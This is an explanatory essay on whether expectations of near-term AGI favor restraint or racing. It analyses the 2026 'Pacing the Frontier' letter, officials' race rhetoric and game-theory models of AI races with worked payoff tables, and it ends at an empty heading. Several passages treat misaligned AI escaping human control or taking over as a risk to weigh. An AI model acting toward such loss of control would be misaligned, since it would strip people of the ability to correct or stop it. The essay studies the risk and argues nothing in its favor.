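# Does powerful AI soon mean slowing down or speeding up? The premises that decide

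## Why does "powerful AI soon" not settle whether to slow down or speed up?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as able as skilled humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary somewhat. OpenAI uses the term for AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a higher bar, requiring AI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more able than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, though the Trump administration also uses the word for AI in general, as in the news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

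Many people in the AI industry, and some in government, expect AGI within a few years, a view known as "short timelines". They disagree about what to do. Some want governments or companies to slow or supervise development, and others want their own country or company to build AGI first.

### One forecast, two conclusions

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors and AI capabilities outgrow anyone's ability to control them. The blogger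 Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that its signatories wanted mechanisms for later use, not a change of pace now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* interprets the letter the same way. The signatories turned to government because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Many AI developers had reached that view by then, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

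US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent starts from the same competition and wants the United States to win it. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported that he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI in June. He went further on September 8, saying at a Breitbart News event in Washington that if China won the race there would be no tomorrow for the United States, and that if China pulled far ahead in AI, nothing else would matter, including the defense budget. 魏 (2026), in *若AI競賽中國贏了！貝森特：美國將沒有明天、一切不再重要*, relayed the remarks from Bloomberg for Taiwan's *Liberty Times* and interpreted them as aimed at local opposition to data centers. A week later, Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reported that Bessent had described Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as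 a step toward AGI while urging Congress to back American open-source AI against China.

Two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies regard the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving.

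Neither Bessent nor Trump gave a date in these remarks, so they are imperfect examples of people reasoning from short timelines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is a better example. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted AGI within years and superintelligence soon after, and concluded that in the race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". His forecast is nearly the same as that of the letter's signatories.

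The forecast of powerful AI soon has decent support. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 on a set of mostly software-based tasks, reaching about an hour for the best model of early 2025. By the summer of 2026, models were exceeding what the tests could measure. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond as saying that METR was unable to evaluate model autonomy beyond 13 hours. The trend makes short timelines more likely, but it doesn't fix a date for AGI, because software is only part of intellectual work.

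### The arguments written out

Two definitions first. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. Restraint means accepting slower AI development for safety's sake, whether by choice, by rule or by agreement. The case for restraint then goes roughly like this, with "decisive" after each premise that does the work of picking a direction:

1. AGI will probably arrive within a few years.
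2. At the present pace, developers will not have learned to align it by then. *(decisive)*
3. Misaligned AGI could bring loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. That would be a catastrophe for everyone, the builder included. *(decisive)*
4. Safety researchers would make good use of extra time. *(decisive)*
5. Slowing down would not just hand the frontier to a rival who takes the same risks or worse ones. *(decisive)*
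6. So developers should slow down.

The case for racing opens with the same sentence:

1. AGI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage over everyone else. *(decisive)*
3. It would be far worse for a rival to have that advantage than for us to have it. *(decisive)*
4. The rival will press on whatever we do. *(decisive)*
5. Going faster makes a real difference to who is first. *(decisive)*
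6. The extra danger that haste creates is smaller than the danger of losing. *(decisive)*
7. So we should race.

The forecast appears in both lists, so it cannot be what separates them, but it does raise the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives soon, and let *D* be how much better racing turns out than restraint if AGI does arrive soon. *D* is negative when restraint is better. Assume for simplicity that the choice hardly matters if AGI is still far off. The expected advantage of racing is then about *p* × *D*. Someone who moves from *p* = 0.1 to *p* = 0.8 should care eight times as much about the decision, but no value of *p* makes racing the better choice if *D* is negative.

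Timing does affect *D* somewhat. A short timeline leaves researchers less time to solve alignment, which favors restraint. It also leaves diplomats less time to negotiate an agreement and build the means of checking it, which counts against relying on one. And it makes today's leader more likely to still be ahead when AGI arrives. Either side can use this point, because a leader has a better chance of winning and also more room to slow down. These effects pull in different directions, so the net result depends on the other premises.

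In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that sincere disputes about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to progress and what they expect it to be able to do. He has a point about many critics of the employees' letter, who expect better chatbots and better medicine, while its supporters expect machines that redesign themselves. But his post also includes people who agree that the danger is close and still differ on policy. Hammond thinks that the leading US companies are about to automate AI research completely and feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing on even though all would gain from stopping together. He therefore wants an industry body, with limited exemptions from antitrust law, that could coordinate delays. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that the companies face such a dilemma. He thinks the situation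 is so dangerous that doing capabilities research at a leading lab is already irrational for anyone, and that a lab that stopped would make it easier for the rest to stop. Mowshowitz is somewhere between them. All three expect powerful AI soon, but they disagree about how great the danger is and how others would respond.

### Two published lists of premises

Other writers have already broken the case for racing into separate claims. Mateusz, in a post written at the research organization Convergence Analysis, divides it into four theses about the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions that typically motivate racing by any major power. Both lists use Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means superiority large enough to allow complete world domination.

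| Question | Mateusz | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Is it achievable soon? | The US can build decisive AI in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment | Building AGI soon is technically feasible |
| Would it be decisive? | An AI technology that gives a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle | Controlling AGI while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage |
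| Does it matter who gets it? | It would be good, other things being equal, for the US to get this advantage first | A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets it |
| What about rivals? | Racing is the best way for US values to prevail, even if rivals react with hostility | Some other actor is racing to AGI or is likely to |

The rows match less neatly than the table suggests. On the question of who wins, the assumption in the right-hand column is much easier to accept, because a person can dread domination by China without thinking that American domination would be good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deliberately address the more modest question of whether racing serves a nation's own interest. They note that a moral case for racing would also need the claim that this nation's victory is much better for the world.

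The row on rivals obscures a bigger difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's assumption is about what a rival is doing or will do. Mateusz's thesis also covers what the American effort would provoke, such as a matching Chinese project or, in the extreme, a pre-emptive strike. It compares racing with the other strategies open to the United States, and finishing ahead of China is not enough to make it true, because an arms race can leave both sides worse off even if one gains relative power. The thesis is therefore less a premise than the conclusion, since anyone who accepts that racing is the best bet after rivals have reacted has nothing left to infer. Mateusz complains, fairly, that debates tend to go straight to this thesis and treat the other three as background.

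Even if all four assumptions in the right-hand column are true, it does not follow that racing is the right choice. In part of their paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the four for the sake of argument, then argue that a race would raise the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. The case for racing also needs the claim about danger, which is its sixth line above.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give three further arguments that advocates of racing might use. One is that aligned AGI would bring great benefits, such as cures for diseases, and that people should have them sooner. Another appeals to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research and so brings both AGI and a decisive advantage closer. The third is that alignment research may depend on having powerful models, both to study and to use as researchers, in which case slowing AI down also slows the work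 that the delay was meant to help. If so, the premise that safety researchers would make good use of extra time is doubtful, even if alignment is very hard.

### Restraint comes in degrees

"Slow down" covers a wide range of requests. Pacing, as the term is used in 2026, means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine to the car. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in writing to pause AI development, reminding them of their companies' earlier promises to stop if the technology became too dangerous. A Future of Life Institute letter from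 October 2025 goes furthest, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It had more than 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

The more a proposal would slow its supporters down, the more the case for it depends on the other premises. If a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, a required safety test that delays its models by one month still leaves it five months ahead, even if the rival doesn't slow down. A one-year halt would put it six months behind unless the rival also halted. A person can therefore support required tests and oppose a halt without contradiction. Supporting the test requires little more than believing that some models might be dangerous, while supporting the halt also requires believing either that the rival will stop or that the danger is large enough to make falling behind the less harmful option.

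People who disagree about nearly everything else can also support the same modest request. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, another signatory, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, which he calls a very rough number. Ball expects things to go extraordinarily well if people are even moderately prudent. Both could sign because the letter asked only for the ability to slow down later. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similarly conditional position. He wrote, according to Axios, that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. That is a reason to slow down at some point, but it doesn't settle when or by how much.

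Racing is also a matter of degree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an actor as racing if the goal of reaching AGI before others primarily drives its decisions about AI development, so a racing actor can still take some precautions. In November Bessent announced that Washington and Beijing expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. This was part of a planned dialogue on "superintelligence", here meaning AI in general. Trump had settled the alert system with Xi Jinping in September, while saying that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. These positions are compatible because a warning channel doesn't slow development. The US response to a rule that delayed American models would be a stronger test of what drives its policy.

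Whether short timelines favor restraint or racing, and how much of either, depends on these further premises:

1. **Payoffs:** whether each side does better by racing whatever the other does, or only if the other races too.
2. **Alignment:** how hard it is, and how much extra time would help.
3. **The lead:** how far ahead the front-runner is, and whether its lead would survive a slowdown.
4. **Dominance:** whether the first country to build AGI could impose its will on the others.
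5. **Offense and defense:** whether advanced AI helps attackers more than defenders.
6. **The winner's identity:** how much it matters which country or company gets there first.
7. **Reciprocity:** whether rivals, China above all, would answer restraint with restraint.
8. **Verification and enforcement:** whether anyone could check that the parties to a slowdown were keeping to it, and make them do so.
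9. **The cost of error:** whether it would be worse to race wrongly or to hold back wrongly.

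## What kind of game is an AI race?

Samuel Hammond thinks the leading AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, and Geoffrey Irving disagrees. Both take the danger seriously, so they disagree about payoffs, meaning how well each player does under each combination of choices. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives a precise way to state this disagreement.

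### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma at the research organization RAND in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In it, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

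Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers below to show how advocates of racing see AI. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, so it is A's dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

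In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together. Either can go off after hares instead, which make a smaller meal but need no partner. A hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. The numbers here are also from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think that AI looks like this once the arguments are in:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
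| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B holds back, A should too (5 against 3), and if B races, A should race (1 against 0). Game theorists call a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both race. The stag hunt has two, and both players prefer the one in which both hold back.

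The difference matters most for agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back, so an agreement lasts only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating. In a stag hunt, a government that trusts its rival to comply has no reason to cheat. A 2026 essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, concludes that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement in that case, and that the hard part would be verification and assurance. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that if each side assumes the other will race, both will, even though both could have settled on restraint.

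Calling AI an arms race doesn't settle which game it is, because nuclear weapons gave rise to both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In the essay's example, a country loses 1 by building a bomb but can then take 2 from an unarmed rival. If both countries build, each loses 1 and takes nothing, so building is a prisoner's dilemma. Launching is a stag hunt. If only one country strikes, it suffers retaliation and ends up at −2, while the country it hit ends up at −5. If both strike, each gets −4, and if neither does, each gets 0. Each country therefore prefers peace if the other keeps the peace, but would rather strike if the other is going to.

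### How Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from one game to the other

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move between the two tables in three steps, changing one kind of payoff each time.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | One races alone (racer / other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view of racing's advocates | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 2 each |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 each | 4 / 0 | **1 each** |
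| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 each | **3** / 0 | 1 each |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | **5 each** | 3 / 0 | 1 each |

Lowering the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 makes the bad equilibrium worse but does not change what either side should do. Racing is still better than restraint, by 4 to 3 against a restrained rival and by 1 to 0 against a racing one. Showing that a race would be terrible for everyone therefore doesn't, by itself, give either side a reason to stay out of it. The deciding question is whether a country would want to race when its rival is *not* racing.

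The next step cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. Racing ties with restraint if the rival holds back and beats it if the rival races, so a player with any doubt that the rival will hold back would race.

The last step, raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, produces the stag hunt and is also the easiest to challenge. It assumes that restraint brings the benefits of successful cooperation and deterrence, which someone who thinks a deal with China is hopeless won't accept. But the game can become a stag hunt without this step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the dangers of haste only when both countries race, though a country racing alone could also lose control of what it builds. If that danger lowers the lone racer's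 payoff from 4 to below 3, each country does best under mutual restraint, even if restraint is still worth only 3.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant two assumptions that might motivate the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race would make great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

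Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. A country that races gives its rival grounds to think that it must race too, and may persuade the rival, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. The payoff tables leave out this influence because they treat the two choices as independent.

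### A worked example

Carlsmith's example includes the risk of extinction in the payoffs. Suppose a country thinks the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has a strong case for rushing too, since winning means a lower risk and a better world if humanity survives. If the rival is holding back, rushing to win would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

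Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on the outcomes that humanity survives, so add some. Let the country value its own victory at 1, its rival's victory at *v*, and extinction at 0. If neither rushes, the world that results is somewhere between the two victories, say halfway, at (1 + *v*)/2. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning. The country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
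|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2 = 0.45(1 + *v*) | 0.4*v* |
| **Country races** | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4*v* = 0.25 + 0.2*v* |

When the rival holds back, restraint is better if 0.45(1 + *v*) is more than 0.5, which means *v* above 1/9. When the rival races, racing beats yielding for any *v* up to 1. If both countries see things this way, the game is a stag hunt when *v* is above 1/9 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below. (Both can hold mirror-image beliefs about who is the safer builder, though at least one of them must be wrong.)

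One-ninth is a low threshold. A country that thinks its rival's victory is only a fifth as good as its own still does better by holding back if its rival does. The threshold is low because a rival that holds back can't win, so the value of its victory affects this comparison only as part of the value of the shared world, which must be worth more than 5/9 of an outright win. The result depends much more on how much a slowdown reduces the risk. If mutual restraint cut the risk only to 40%, it would yield 0.3(1 + *v*), and *v* would have to exceed 2/3.

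The calculation so far assumes that only the winner's AI matters. Carlsmith notes that a second racer could add risk, because the two countries' alignment efforts might fail for different reasons. If both efforts must succeed and their failures are independent, the chance of avoiding extinction when both race is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Racing against a racing rival then has an expected value of 0.2 × (1 + *v*)/2, or 0.1(1 + *v*), while yielding still gives 0.4*v*. Yielding is better when *v* exceeds 1/3. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. The game remains a stag hunt when *v* is between 1/9 and 1/3, and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below 1/9.

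### How much danger turns the dilemma into a stag hunt?

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* answers this with a simpler model, in which nothing happens if neither side builds. A side that builds alone gets either a win, worth *W*, or, with probability *P*, doom, worth −*D*. Building alone is worse than joint restraint if *P* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, for the reason given above. Fear of a Chinese victory is a reason to race if China is racing, but in this model it can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

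The result depends mostly on the ratio of *D* to *W*, which is a value judgment that people will make differently. One reader of the essay objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure aging might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever, which makes *W* larger and raises the threshold. The author doubts that most government decision-makers think this way, but allows that the heads of AI companies might.

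*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has much higher thresholds. When players can choose only between always developing safely and always developing unsafely, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the maximum risk of disaster reaches about 51%. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium until that risk exceeds about 92%. The thresholds are so high partly because a disaster in this game only wipes out the player's winnings. Someone who sees extinction as an enormous loss, rather than a forgone prize, will tolerate far less risk.

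### How carefully would the racers race?

In the games so far, each side chooses whether to race. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that everyone races and ask how much safety each team gives up. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winning team gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

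How safe the winner is depends on what the teams know about each other:

- **No team knows any capability, including its own.** Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1.
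- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The most capable team always wins. Its safety level is its capability divided by *en* − *e* + 1, again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk.
- **Every team knows every capability.** The most capable team wins again, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. To catch up, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by Δ. That is not worth doing if the leader's safety is Δ/*e* or lower, so the leader settles at Δ/*e*. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions.

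When *μ* = 2, a team that drops all precautions can make up for a capability gap equal to half the full range. Their formulas then give the following risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
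| **5 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model, and so, surprisingly, does more knowledge. Ignorance is always safest, but there are exceptions to the effects of knowledge and the number of teams. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42% under full knowledge and 56% under private knowledge. Extra teams can also lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

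In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation was close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now compare their models on public benchmarks, so the no-information column fits them less well. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and merging them. Their model can't show whether a country should race, because no team in it can choose not to build.

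### The RAND model, and what happens as AGI gets closer

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, where *c* represents the risk of catastrophe.

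Suppose *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and being first is worth an extra 60, so it gains 12. In general the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the gain is more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, it is an equilibrium for both sides to hold to the baseline, and the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt. A big first-mover advantage therefore makes racing dominant only if accelerating also substantially changes a country's chance of being first.

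In this model, both sides accelerating is also always an equilibrium, even if *c* is huge, because a single accelerating country triggers the whole cost and its rival adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one, as happens in Carlsmith's example when the risk of joint racing rises to 80%.

They also let the game run over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Let *C* be what each earns in a round when both keep to the baseline, and *F* what a country earns by accelerating alone. If countries stick to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

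((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

Shorter timelines mean a lower *p*. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation is easier when *p* is high, because the interim returns count for more. But that holds only if the gain from accelerating exceeds the cost *c*. With the gain of 12 from above and a cost of 8, at *p* = 0.9 restraint needs to yield only 0.44 more per round than accelerating alone, and at *p* = 0.5 it needs to yield 4 more. If the cost is 20, the effect reverses. Restraint survives at *p* = 0.9 if accelerating alone yields up to 0.89 more per round, and at *p* = 0.5 if it yields up to 8 more. So in this model short timelines make restraint harder to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma and easier in a stag hunt.

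Repetition also makes threats possible. Two countries could keep to the baseline on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will do so from then on. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, this works even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both countries do better in the meantime under joint restraint than under joint acceleration. But neither country can punish cheating that it doesn't detect. Repetition doesn't always help, either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. It finds that repeated play and preemptive strikes both strengthen the competitive incentives, while shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

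*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to an all-out race. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favor pacing. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, so fast safety research alone won't necessarily end a race.

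### Real players

A player acts on the risks it perceives, which may differ from the real ones. Suppose country A accepts Carlsmith's estimates, while country B thinks the extinction risk is 5% if anyone races and 1% if neither does. Each values its own victory at 1 and the other's at 0.5. B expects 0.95 from racing alone and 0.74 from joint restraint, so it races even if A holds back. A would have held back if B did, but now it races too, because racing gives it 0.35 instead of 0.2. Joint restraint would have given it 0.675. Carlsmith makes the same point about people who don't believe in the danger at all. They will race whatever others do and may not even want everyone to slow down, which is worse than either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

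More players make this problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may determine the outcome. If nine of ten developers correctly judge that it is unsafe to proceed, the tenth can still cause a disaster by proceeding.

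A state is also not a single player with one set of payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the pace of their companies, but companies also try to direct governments. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The Trump administration says that America must win, yet it has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions. That decision is easier to explain if the government also listens to Nvidia than if its only aim is to stay ahead.

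Finally, in the simplest models, each side chooses once, without seeing what the other does. Real governments and companies choose repeatedly and see some of each other's moves. That should help in a stag hunt, because a country can hold back a little and watch for a response before it holds back more. But as Rendall and colleagues note, AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles. A country may slow down without its rival noticing, or its rival may notice but suspect a secret project.

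## How hard must alignment be before racing stops being worth it?

Carlsmith's example favored restraint largely because it assumed that a slowdown would cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 10%. So a government needs to know how large the risk is and how much of it a slowdown would remove. Both depend on how hard alignment is.

If alignment is easy, developers will solve it at full speed, and a slowdown adds little safety. If it is so hard that nobody could solve it in the time gained, a temporary slowdown just postpones the danger, and only a lasting halt would help. A temporary slowdown is most valuable when the difficulty is between these extremes, so that researchers would succeed with a few more years but fail without them.

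### A break-even point

Take a country whose rival is willing to hold back. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if the country races. Winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0, so racing yields 1 − *r*. Suppose that mutual restraint divides the risk by five, as in Carlsmith's example, and leads to a shared order worth *m*. Restraint then yields (1 − *r*/5)*m*, and it beats racing when

*r* > (1 − *m*)/(1 − *m*/5).

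If *m* is 0.6, restraint wins once *r* is above about 45%. If *m* is 0.9, it wins above about 12%.

Dividing the risk by five may be optimistic. Let *k* be the share of the risk that remains after a slowdown, so that the threshold becomes (1 − *m*)/(1 − *km*):

| Share of the risk that remains (*k*) | Restraint wins if *m* = 0.6 and *r* is above | Restraint wins if *m* = 0.9 and *r* is above |
|---|---|---|
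| None | 40% | 10% |
| One fifth | 45% | 12% |
| One half | 57% | 18% |
| Nine tenths | 87% | 53% |
| All of it | never | never |

In the last row, extra time doesn't improve safety, so both options carry the same risk and racing wins at any *r* whenever *m* is below 1. In the higher rows, the threshold changes surprisingly little. A slowdown that only halves the risk is nearly as good a reason for restraint as one that removes it, at least when *m* is 0.9. The exact value of *k* matters most when extra time barely reduces the risk.

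Estimates of *r* vary widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites three. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the risk at 75% if AI development runs at full speed. Samotsvety Forecasting put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, so they are only roughly comparable. If a slowdown leaves a fifth of the risk and *m* is 0.9, restraint is better under the two forecasting groups' figures and racing is better under the survey medians. If *m* is 0.6 instead, restraint is better only under the 75% figure.

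To add a lasting halt to the comparison, we assume that a world that never builds AGI is worth 0.3, because it is safe from misaligned AGI but misses the benefits. We keep *m* at 0.9. The risks below are made up to represent three levels of difficulty, and the best option in each row is in bold.

| How hard alignment is | Risk at full speed | Risk after a slowdown | Racing | Temporary slowdown | Lasting halt |
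|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 1% | **0.95** | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Solvable with a few more years | 50% | 10% | 0.50 | **0.81** | 0.30 |
| Out of reach for decades | 95% | 94% | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.30** |

The 0.3 is a value judgment. Someone who thinks a world without AGI would be nearly as good as one with it will prefer the halt in the middle row too.

### What would a year's delay buy?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates top human experts at virtually everything. In his main scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. The model includes two sources of danger: "state hazard", which builds up each month that an AI of a given capability is in operation, and "step hazard", which comes with each advance in capability, however slowly developers make it. By itself, slowing down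 adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. It reduces the total risk only if safety researchers use the extra time to learn how to make later AI safer.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a regime of outside assessors and government risk caps would cut the 75% risk to about 40%. He treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the period. For the pause to reduce the risk that much, each month of safety research at its usual share of computing power would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

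The next table shows the results of Gan's equation for different levels of that productivity, with the full-speed risk held at 75%. The last column shows how valuable a shared order must be for a pause to beat racing.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a one-year pause | The pause beats racing if *m* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Twice Gan's fitted value | 17% | 0.30 |
| Gan's fitted value | 40% | 0.42 |
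| Half of it | 57% | 0.58 |
| Zero | 76% | 1.03 |

If research during a pause is useless, pausing makes things slightly worse, and a shared order would have to be worth at least as much as outright victory to justify it. If research is even half as productive as the fitted value, *m* needs to be only 0.58. That threshold is low mostly because the starting risk of 75% makes racing so unattractive, so someone who doubts the 75% should doubt this column too.

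Gan's main concern is that regulators must write their rules before they know which row of the table applies. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the danger below about 1.6% per month for each of three companies and to delay AI progress by no more than a year. It can keep both promises only if productivity is at least 57% of the fitted value, and even that may not be enough.

Each additional year of delay probably also helps less than the one before. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest gains first. He also describes Nick Bostrom's argument that, since delay has downsides of its own, whether to delay depends on how fast the risk falls, even if it starts at 99%.

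### Keeping safety ahead of capability

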